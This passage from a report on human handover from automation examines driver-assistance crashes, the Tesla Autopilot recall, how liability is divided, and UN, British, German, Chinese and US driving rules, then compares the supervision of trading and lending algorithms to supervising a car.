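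This was in effect a requested handover, although a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching anyway. The driver responded in about a second, much faster than the average takeover in the experiments. At 116 km/h, a driver who takes a second to respond and then brakes fully needs roughly 100 metres to stop on a dry road. The recorded speeds suggest she had between 60 and 120 metres, so full braking might have prevented the crash or only made it less severe. She pressed the brake pedal less than halfway, but few drivers would know within a second whether to brake, swerve or do both.

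The timeline comes from the maker, which had an obvious interest in how the sequence looked, and it doesn't establish how early the driver could have seen the roadworks. It is weaker evidence than the American reports, in which investigators could compare several recorders. (Chinese regulators tightened their rules after the crash.)

### Time to see and time to act

| Crash | Time available to see the hazard | Warning of the hazard | Driver's first response |
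|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | About 3.9 s | 0.2 s before impact | 0.02 s before impact |
| Mountain View | About 6 s after the car began to leave its lane | None | None |
| San Antonio | About 12 s | None on record | None |
| Philadelphia | Up to 5 s | At most 0.2 s, if it sounded | None |
| Tongling | Unknown | 2 to 4 s before impact | About 1 s after the warning |

The drivers in the four American crashes had about as much time to respond as drivers in the simulators, and much more in San Antonio. But no alarm sounded when that time began, and the drivers glanced too briefly or looked at something else.

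Regularly glancing up may not help much. The NTSB cites an experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had been looking inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and didn't crash. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, drivers took two seconds and crashed more often. Everyone in the experiment was driving by hand, so people who expect the car to avoid hazards automatically might do worse.

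People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. In laboratory tests that the board cites, people could often recognise a hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% did, people who saw brief clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. In his 11,000 miles with the car, the San Antonio driver must have seen a road with nothing stopped on it almost every time he glanced at it.

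An earlier alarm would probably have helped in Tempe, where the software had the information a second before using it. In San Antonio, there is no sign that the car had recognised the Honda, so a louder or faster alarm would have made no difference. Improvement there would have to come from better sensors, a lower maximum speed or stricter monitoring of the driver.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can require a maker to recall cars with a safety defect. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, it had enough data to estimate how long the hazard had been visible before impact. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19.

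The agency concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for automation that operated so freely. It found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency thus treated inattention as a foreseeable result of the design, whereas a traffic court would treat it as the driver's mistake.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in America with Autopilot. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to the remedy, an over-the-air software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autosteer, the steering function, for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

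NHTSA closed the original investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. Teslas with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency had concerns from its own tests. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. No monitoring system will prevent every crash, so some are expected after a recall, and the agency has to establish whether drivers became more attentive.

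Two later inquiries concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In October 2024, NHTSA began examining four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In October 2025, it opened a second inquiry into reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane, partly to determine whether drivers had any warning and enough time to intervene. By then, the agency had still not announced a conclusion about the Autopilot remedy. NHTSA's defects office has also investigated Ford's BlueCruise, according to WardsAuto.

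### Who takes the blame

The NTSB does not decide who is at fault, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors and juries have to reach their own conclusions, and they tend to ask a narrower question than investigators do. Prosecutors need a defendant to charge, while the NTSB can list a state government among the factors that contributed to a crash.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technical system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice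 blocked the speed sensors, the crew lost control, and much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' errors.

The Uber case seems to fit. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year, a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Nobody at Uber faced charges for discarding the pedestrian's tracking history, delaying the alarm, removing the second operator or not watching the videos.

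But Vasquez was partly responsible. Watching the road was her job, company policy forbade using a phone, and an attentive driver could probably have stopped. Elish's point is stronger as a claim about how blame is divided. Vasquez's employer could have predicted her misconduct and had the means to detect it, but only she was prosecuted.

In 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

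In the Florida case, the jury ordered Tesla to pay most of the damages, although it held the driver twice as responsible for the crash. That counts against any claim that having a human operator always protects the manufacturer from liability. However, two California juries had sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, so one verdict doesn't establish a trend. Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the Florida verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

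Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that he had accepted responsibility from the start. It also argued that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. Carmakers generally reply that they warn drivers clearly and that a driver who ignores the warnings is responsible for the result. In its manual, Ford instructs drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warns that the system does not relieve them of their duty of care. Ford also points out that it monitors whether drivers pay attention, according to Newsday.

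This reply is strongest in a case like Philadelphia. Drivers know without a manual not to drive drunk at 72 miles per hour through a work zone with a phone in hand, and Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the driver with DUI homicide. The reply is weaker in San Antonio, where the driver had received general warnings, but the manual did not specifically say that cruise control would ignore a stopped car at his speed, and the monitoring system counted his glances as attention. On the Swedish test track, drivers who had been told that the car might not react to an object still drove into one. If a maker knows that many drivers will behave this way despite a warning, the warning may settle whether the driver is at fault but not whether the design is acceptable.

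### What crash reports leave out

Every investigation begins with a crash, so the reports can't establish how often handovers fail. Distraction appears in all four American cases, but measuring how much it raises the risk would also require knowing how many equally distracted drivers used the same roads at the same times without crashing. If most drivers there were equally distracted, distraction would be a poor predictor of crashes even though it is common in them.

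Investigators almost never hear about the crashes that drivers prevent. In San Antonio, a woman driving a Chevrolet by hand came upon the same stopped Honda, changed lane and drove on. Investigators know about her only because the Ford hit the Honda some seconds later and she saw the crash in her mirror. Huang had told people close to him that Autopilot had steered towards the same gore area on earlier trips. He evidently corrected it each time, and nobody would have investigated those trips if he had not later crashed.

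The crash records have gaps. Ford's monitoring module stored only the last five seconds before each impact, so investigators can't tell how long the San Antonio driver had been looking back and forth between the screen and the road. Another module in his car should have stored what the sensors had detected, but it recorded nothing, perhaps because the power failed. The NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver because neither gave an interview. It therefore inferred from their behaviour that they relied too heavily on automation, but a drunk or distracted person might have behaved in much the same way in a car without BlueCruise.

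Investigators already know where the hazard was when they calculate whether an attentive driver had time to stop. If they conclude that the driver did, they are assuming someone who looked in the right place soon enough and understood what was there. The driver just ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia noticed the stopped cars and swerved around them, but she lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road.

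Some crashes nearly escape notice. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee monitoring an internet forum for Mach-E owners found a post by the driver. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

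## How road regulators divide the task between driver and machine

Regulators have to decide before a crash who must act, and when. Some of their rules keep the driver responsible and require the car to check that she is watching. Others let her look away, but the car has to keep driving safely until she is ready to take over, and stop by itself if she never responds. Under the most demanding rules, the car can't rely on anyone inside it to take over. These approaches correspond roughly to Levels 2, 3 and 4.

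Many of the detailed rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the EU, Japan, South Korea and others apply UNECE regulations under a 1958 agreement and recognise each other's approvals. A separate 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, produces templates that each country can choose whether to adopt. The regulations and templates cover the car, while national law determines whether a driver has committed an offence and who pays for a crash.

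### A responsible driver and a car that checks on her

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems and keeps the driver responsible throughout. The drafters accept that drivers will supervise a better system less closely, so they require the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes.

Suppose she looks away at motorway speed and the maker uses all the time that the regulation allows.

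| Seconds after she looks away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 | Asked her to look at the road |
| 8 | Repeated the request more insistently, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | Told her to take control at once |
| 18 | Begun to stop by itself |

At 130 km/h the car travels 650 metres in those 18 seconds. If the car has to begin such a stop more than once, the driver can't use the system again until she restarts the car.

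The 2024 text also required a reminder when the driver's hands had been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the car could confirm that her eyes were on the road. It left blank paragraphs for later rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the system starts itself. S&P Global reports that the regulation now permits hands-free driving on motorways and lane changes started by the system.

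Allowing hands-free driving may reduce safety less than expected, at least for obstacles ahead, because holding the wheel made no visible difference on the Swedish test track. System-initiated manoeuvres change the driver's job more. A driver who asks for a lane change already knows why the car is moving, but when the car chooses one, she has to notice the decision, judge it and stop it if it is wrong. The 2024 text calls for at least three seconds' notice where possible, and the car may not start a manoeuvre while it is warning her about inattention. About three seconds was too short for some drivers on the Swedish track.

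Regulation 171 addresses several weaknesses that investigators found after the two Ford crashes. A car must have automatic emergency braking, and the Level 2 system may not suppress it. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road. When the car detects a lower speed limit, it must slow to match it, although the maker may let the driver reject the change. Makers must also have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away briefly, as the San Antonio driver did. But UNECE lets them choose the strategy, and a glance at the road can still count as renewed attention after 0.2 seconds, the figure Ford used.

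The drafters acknowledge the main weakness of monitoring, which looks for physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Nearly all the drivers on the Swedish track would have passed an eye-tracking test in the last two seconds before they reached the object.

The regulation also relies on the driver to make up for what the car can't do. The drafters expect that some cars won't follow every country's traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre, and treat the driver's involvement as a way to compensate. A manufacturer must list any limits that its system cannot detect, and persuade the approval authority that the car is safe despite them. Having a human backup makes this easier, whether or not the driver does the job well.

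### A car that keeps driving until someone takes over

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it makes an emergency stop because the driver is unresponsive.

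Imagine a driver watching a film at 130 km/h as her exit approaches.

1. The car keeps checking that she is in her seat, belted and able to respond. It needs at least two signs of this within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head. If it can't find them, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a takeover request.
2. Because the car knows about the exit in advance, it must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unexpected limit, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.
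3. The film stops, because the car must shut off entertainment on its own screens. A film on her phone would carry on.
4. The car continues to drive. Within four seconds, it has to make the request more insistent by adding vibration.
5. If she hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request, but it can start at once after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second each second.

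At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds and another 160 or so while it brakes, so the request must come at least half a kilometre before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

The ten seconds are for the driver to take back control. If a hazard appears suddenly, the car, not the driver, has to avoid a crash. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates. Ford did not expect its cruise control to do this above 65 miles per hour. In most takeover experiments, by contrast, the driver had to avoid the crash.

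The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how quickly the car has to react. If it is closing on the other vehicle at v metres per second and can brake at 6 m/s², it needs v²/12 metres to lose that speed. At the original closing speed, it would cover this distance in v/12 seconds. The drafters add 0.35 seconds for delay:

time to collision > v/12 + 0.35

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car must avoid the collision if more than 1.18 seconds remain before impact when the other vehicle enters the lane, provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The average driver in the takeover experiments would not yet have taken the controls in so short a time.

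This suits what people can do much better than a duty to watch continuously. Most drivers in the experiments took over in less than ten seconds, though their steering took longer to settle. A driver who needs more time may end up taking over while the car is stopping on a motorway.

Silent failures remain a weakness, and some requirements are less strict at higher speeds. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who walks out in full view, but above that speed it only needs strategies to make a collision less likely.

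Even after the system has UN approval, a country has to change its own traffic law before anyone can use it there. S&P Global reports that only a few have done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

### When the driver must act without an alarm

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017, lets a driver turn away from the road while a Level 3 system is on, but she must stay alert enough to respond. She has to take over without delay if the system requests it. She must also take over if she realises, or ought to realise from "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Heavy snow, for example, could require her to take over even if the car drives on without issuing a takeover request.

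The German duty provides a second chance to catch some silent failures. A person watching a film may well notice snow, a siren or a violent vibration, and it would be odd to let her ignore them. But it is hard to decide what was obvious to someone whom the law had allowed to look away, and a court will do so after a crash, when the cause is much easier to see. If people in her position rarely notice such signs, the duty will prevent few crashes and mostly determine who gets the blame.

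Britain chose a clearer dividing line. In their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, proposed that a vehicle should count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is monitoring it. The evidence persuaded them that people are bad at passive monitoring, and they thought it unfair to prosecute someone for failing at a task that people can't reliably do. Under their proposal, the person in the seat must respond to a clear takeover request, but the car's safety may not depend on her spotting trouble without one.

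Parliament largely followed them in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. The government must set safety principles with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" when an authorised self-driving feature is on and she could control the vehicle but isn't doing so. If the car runs a red light while she watches a film, she has not committed a driving offence. The company responsible for the car's authorisation answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be qualified and fit to drive, which means she can't be drunk. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

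A takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", starts a transition period. During that period the car must keep driving safely, and the user-in-charge keeps her immunity until she takes control or the period ends. If she has not taken control by then, she may be liable for what happens next as if she were driving. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, so both have a duty after the period ends.

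The Act doesn't specify how long the period must be. *Clearing the road ahead* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, explains that ministers will settle the details in secondary legislation and technical standards. DWF wants every car to have standard alerts and the same period, and wants that period to be longer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157. Standard alerts would help people who switch between cars. A standard minimum period might help too, although the experiments don't point to one figure that suits every driver and situation.

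British law handles compensation separately from prosecution. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victims when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker or others. Injured people therefore don't have to prove a fault in the software, but DWF points out that everyone will depend on time-stamped records of whether the system was on.

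Britain is still putting most of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into effect and plans to finish in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 a commuter can't yet rely on user-in-charge immunity. A call for evidence on safety, licensing, insurance and penalties closed in March 2026, and the law firm DWF was still waiting for the government's response in June. Ministers have moved faster on permits for robotaxis and automated buses, which are likely to be the first large-scale use of automated vehicles.

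### Rules that count on nobody in the car

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set out an EU approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. Germany had passed a law in 2021 that allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Under the German law, a vehicle that can't continue must reach a safe state by itself. A human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously.

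In Britain, a licensed company will be responsible for journeys without a user-in-charge. DWF expects these operators to supervise trips and provide limited remote assistance, and wants them to show good repute, financial standing and competence before they get a licence.

Under this approach, no one has to rescue a moving car after a long period of inattention. It also puts responsibility on a company, which, unlike a private driver, can record every journey, hire engineers and change the software.

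Removing the driver as a backup makes a car much harder to engineer and to prove safe, because there is no longer a driver who might catch its errors. Makers can make the task easier by restricting where and when the car works, but buyers then get less for their money. Remote supervisors can't be expected to correct errors that the car hasn't detected.

### The 2026 rules

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries in the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, the template under the 1998 agreement. Both apply from Level 3 upward, while Level 2 remains under Regulation 171.

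The new texts separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that when a feature needs a fallback user, the car must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This extends the principle of Regulation 157 to any road on which a maker can show that its system is safe.

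UNECE has also changed how a maker proves that a car is safe enough. Regulation 157 sets many requirements as distances, speeds and times. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the new texts rely more on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case" than on tests with a pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account, notes that the draft global text set no quantitative performance requirements.

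This approach suits cars that may face millions of situations, since a maker can design a car to pass a fixed test and still leave it unsafe elsewhere. It also lets a maker justify a longer warning for a driver who is allowed to be more distracted. But approval now depends heavily on how well officials can challenge the maker's written argument about its own product. Two authorities might reach different conclusions about the same takeover request.

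Some details about handover were still unsettled shortly before the vote. In April 2026, Britain proposed guidance on how a car should respond to instructions from police and other road safety officials. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car with a fallback user could meet the requirement by transferring control to that person. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe and lawful place when the car leaves its operational design domain.

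The regulation for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the text takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The earliest likely date is the end of January 2027, and at least two rounds of amendments should follow. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

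China has gone further by making its standard compulsory. GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, replacing a voluntary standard from 2024, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that a system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and that a Level 3 system must monitor whether the person can take over.

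Makers must also tell users the system's level of automation, its limits and when the user's role changes. They can use the car's display or a website as well as the manual. Inspectors check the maker's safety processes and safety file, and independent laboratories then run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

China has also tightened its approach to Level 2 since the Tongling crash. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft compulsory standard that would require Level 2 cars to monitor drivers' hands and eyes. S&P Global reports that China prohibits hands-free driving at Level 2 and Level 3. A draft Chinese law would move liability for Level 3 crashes to carmakers, which would give them a stronger reason to get the handover right but might also discourage them from selling Level 3 systems.

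### American law leaves more until afterwards

American carmakers certify their own cars, and the federal government can order a recall if it finds a defect. Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force as of May 2026. In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN template, which the United States doesn't have to turn into law. The Federal Register notice listed the safety of interactions between the user and the system among its subjects.

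US states decide who counts as the driver. In Florida, the automated driving system is legally the operator while it is on, even when a person is in the car. California requires manufacturers to get a permit before offering a Level 3 system to the public. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

A maker can therefore introduce a hands-free Level 2 system across America without prior approval, while a Level 3 version may need permission state by state. Drivers get new features sooner this way, and some may prevent crashes. But a new system may be on public roads before anyone has seriously tested whether owners can supervise it.

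### Why a maker may prefer Level 2

According to S&P Global, the driver is liable at Level 2 and the manufacturer at Level 3. If so, a manufacturer whose Level 2 system can almost drive unsupervised has a reason to keep it at Level 2. It can sell much of the convenience while the driver remains responsible for the rare failures, which are the ones a driver with a very reliable system is least likely to catch.

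The legal difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is less sharp than this suggests. UN regulations don't decide who pays. German law still holds the car's registered keeper liable when a Level 3 system is on, and a victim may have to rely on product liability law to get money from the maker. In Britain, the insurer pays first. In the Florida case, which involved a Level 2 system, the jury held the driver mainly responsible but still made Tesla pay. The incentive depends on how much of the expected cost moves to the maker, even if the maker's share doesn't go from nothing to everything.

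That cost can be roughly estimated. Suppose a car drives 20,000 km at Level 3 over its lifetime, with the average American rates of death and injury given earlier. Suppose also that the maker pays €5 million for every death and €50,000 for every injury. The expected bill would be just under €1,200 per car. The amounts per death and injury are invented, and assuming that the maker is always to blame is pessimistic.

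That is a substantial sum but well below the €6,000 to €7,000 that S&P Global gives as the price of a Level 3 system. The bill for a motorway system would probably be lower, because motorways are safer than the average road. But makers may worry most about risks that the average leaves out. A software fault can affect every car at once, and one case can bring punitive damages, a recall and months of bad publicity.

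The retreat of BMW and Mercedes-Benz from Level 3 is the main test of the incentive. S&P Global expects Mercedes to drop its system from the revised S-Class and EQS. The systems needed lidar (a laser sensor), powerful computers and weather data. Until recently they worked only at up to 60 km/h, in good weather, on approved German motorways. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis had shelved its own system in 2025, citing high cost, difficult validation and limited interest from buyers.

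Cost and weak demand therefore explain a good deal, even if liability played no part. BMW's new Level 2 system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of the cost of a system that lets drivers watch films in a traffic jam, and many buyers would presumably prefer it. But makers have an obvious reason to talk about customers rather than lawsuits, so their statements are weak evidence that liability didn't matter.

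The explanations also overlap. S&P Global attributes the low speeds and narrow conditions partly to makers' liability. If a maker limits a system to slow traffic in good weather because it fears lawsuits, and buyers then find it useless, liability has contributed to the weak demand. These effects can't be separated using the 2026 withdrawals. China may provide better evidence. If its draft law passes and makers still launch Level 3 cars in large numbers, liability is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

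Regulators could reduce the incentive by requiring manufacturers of Level 2 systems to bear more of the cost when drivers predictably stop watching. That would reward better driver monitoring as well as better driving software. It might also lead manufacturers to withdraw features that prevent crashes. The evidence on whether today's Level 2 systems prevent crashes is too weak to show how much safety would be lost.

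### What makers may call their systems

A maker that sells a Level 2 system still wants it to impress buyers. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with no more than a third for each of the names used by four other makers. The survey measured first impressions of the names, not what owners do, but it suggests that a name can lead people to overestimate a system before they have driven the car.

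UNECE forbids manufacturers from misleading customers in consumer materials about a Level 2 system's limits or level of automation. Its drafters add that manufacturers shouldn't advertise with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. Britain's 2024 Act goes further by making some marketing a criminal offence. Ministers can reserve terms for authorised self-driving vehicles, and businesses may not promote other vehicles in ways likely to make people think those vehicles can safely drive themselves unmonitored.

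Since 2023, California has barred makers and dealers from naming or marketing partial automation in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. In December 2025, in a separate case under older rules, the state's motor vehicle department accepted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had been misleading. Tesla changed its marketing, and in February 2026 the department decided not to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. In April 2025, shortly after the Tongling crash, Chinese officials told carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver assistance.

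Such rules are cheap and probably help new owners. They can do less about the trust that drivers develop by using the system, which accurate instructions did not prevent on the Swedish track. The rules also allow informal labels such as "Level 2+", and a buyer could easily take the plus sign to mean that she can watch a little less.

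## The case for seeing the same problem in finance

Writers on finance have approached the handover problem in two ways. Some started with aircraft and industrial plants and asked what happens to people who supervise machines. Others started with driverless cars and worried mainly about machines that nobody supervises. Both groups compare markets with vehicles, but bored supervisors and unsupervised machines need different remedies.

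### From the cockpit to the trading desk

*People Make Poor Monitors for Computers* (2011), a post on the finance blog Macroresilience, made an early version of the argument. It starts with the crash of Air France Flight 447, then turns to the models that banks use to price complicated derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Traders often preferred a simple model to a more accurate one, because they could see where the simple one went wrong and allow for it. But banks wanted to trade more of these contracts, and more intricate ones, so they needed models that novices and salespeople could use. People who work with a model that rarely needs their intervention have little chance to develop judgement of their own, and can't help much when it fails. The bank then blames human error and automates further. This extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to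 a whole profession over a period of years.

In *The ironies of automation ... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for Bainbridge's ironies in three fields that depend heavily on technology. They found that the ironies remained even though computers had become faster and more reliable. Because they worked from published and reported cases, they couldn't tell how widespread the difficulties were.

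A year later, *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) applied the argument to high-frequency trading, in which programs make tiny profits on huge numbers of trades and often hold shares for only a fraction of a second. On this account, traders are left only to set up and monitor the programs and to find and repair faults. A trader can't follow a program's decisions as it makes them, so she checks summaries later, and in quiet markets her attention fades. Her skills also go out of date, because trading has spread across several exchanges since she last did it by hand. While she looks for a fault, other firms' programs may be trading against it for profit, which is a hazard that drivers don't face.

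Baxter and Cartlidge infer these difficulties from Bainbridge's work in psychology, not from measurements of traders. But their argument is about handover itself, because it concerns a person who has to take over and may be unable to. They use aviation as their model, not cars.

### Borrowing the driverless car

Kara Stein, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, compared markets to driverless cars in a speech at Harvard Law School in late 2015. She said that markets had "already gone the way of the robotic, driverless car" without a robust discussion of how to regulate them. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Commissioner Kara Stein* reproduces the speech. Automated trading was already past the testing stage, since estimates of the share of trading done by algorithms routinely exceeded half.

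Stein mentioned a professor's remark that drivers at a four-way stop make eye contact to agree who goes first. She asked where the eyes were when a trading program met something unexpected. Her question was about missing judgement rather than a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. She raised the idea of kill switches, which somebody has to decide to press, but didn't discuss whether that person would be ready. She also wondered about an exam for the programmers, which would test the people who build the system rather than those who step in when it fails. In a later speech, *A Vision for Data at the SEC*, Stein (2016) used the car only as an image, comparing slow regulators to people driving a carriage in the age of Tesla.

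Tony Hughes, an economist at Moody's Analytics, took the levels of driving automation more literally. In *Driverless Cars, and the Prospect of Level 5 Automation in Banking* (2019), he argues that consumer lending reached Level 3 decades ago. A card issuer's software may approve an applicant with a credit score of 820 and reject one with 590, but refer one with 680 to a person. Hughes compares this human review to a driver grabbing the wheel.

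The loan officer's case fits the handover problem only loosely, because the application can wait until she has time to read it. She also handles such cases regularly, so she stays in practice. She is more like the remote worker who clears a stopped vehicle to proceed.

Hughes's comparison with bad weather is more persuasive. Software trained on loans from a growing economy may do well until a recession, when people borrow and spend differently. Adding one recession to the data doesn't solve this, because the next may have a different cause. The 2008 recession, for example, did not resemble the one in the early 1980s, which came with high inflation. Hughes asks whether anyone would ride through threatening weather in a car trained on a single snowstorm. Unlike the meaning of a red light, relationships in lending data can also change abruptly when a law or consumers' tastes change.

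Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) argue the opposite in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. They compare finance to chess and Go, where software excels, because investors have a clear aim, fixed trading rules and masses of data. Both descriptions can be true, since an exchange's rules may stay the same while traders change their behaviour.

Hughes concludes that uncertain periods need "a more experienced hand at the wheel". He assumes that someone with that experience will be available to take over. Hughes could recall only four recessions, three of them during his career. A loan officer who joined after the last one has seen none in the job, and if software has handled all the easy approvals since then, she has had little practice in judging which of them might go wrong.

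Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, gave the comparison its best-known name in *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020), which discusses automated investment advice, online lending, high-frequency trading and digital tokens. She borrows the idea of "edge cases", the unusual situations in which a self-driving car may behave quite differently from a human driver. She expects similar surprises in markets because algorithms work from statistical patterns, while people tend to rely on stories about why things happen. But Allen is mostly concerned with decisions that firms have already delegated to machines, some of them too fast for anyone to interrupt. She uses the comparison with cars to argue for caution before a product spreads, and treats handover as a side issue.

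### Matching the parts

Together, these arguments suggest the following pairs.

| On the road | In trading | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Trader supervising a program | Loan officer reviewing applications |
| Operational design domain | Normal market conditions | Borrowers and an economy like those in the training data |
| Takeover request | Risk alert, such as a breached limit | Referral of a doubtful application |
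| Minimal risk manoeuvre | Halting the program, or all trading | Suspending automatic approvals |

The second row is the weakest. A carmaker can list the conditions in which its system works, and the car can check most of them, but nobody can list the conditions that define a normal market. Economists usually recognise a recession only months after it has begun.

Risk alerts also tend to come later than takeover requests. A Level 3 car should request a takeover while it can still drive, but a loss limit triggers an alert only after the money is lost. Baxter and Cartlidge describe a similar difference between two kinds of circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that pause trading. One kind acts once a price has moved too far, while the other would look for earlier signs of trouble, such as a growing imbalance between buying and selling, and could warn people in advance. Such a warning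 would be much more like a takeover request, provided it didn't go off so often that traders ignored it.

### Too fast for the trader, too slow for the lender

People take about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple sound or light, while the fastest trades in 2013 took about 10 microseconds. Baxter and Cartlidge point out that a system could therefore make tens of thousands of trades before anyone reacted. Understanding a fault takes far longer than noticing a light, and even drivers responding to an alarm usually need seconds.

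In 2012, Cartlidge and Cliff ran laboratory markets in which people traded alongside programs. When the programs responded within 100 milliseconds, people and programs traded with each other less than the researchers would have expected in a fully mixed market. Slowing the programs to human speeds reduced this separation. Some of the programs also had a bug that made them trade at prices far from the market's natural level, which nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the results after the sessions.

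The speed of trading makes handover harder, and impossible in the first moments of a failure, so the first line of defence has to be automatic. Modest delays wouldn't change this. The market data firm Nanex suggested that every quote should last at least 50 milliseconds, which is still only a third of the quickest human response time.

A late response helps more at a trading desk than in a car. A driver who brakes just after hitting a barrier is too late to prevent the crash. If a faulty trading program is losing $10,000 a second (an invented figure), a trader who stops it after one minute instead of ten saves $5.4 million.

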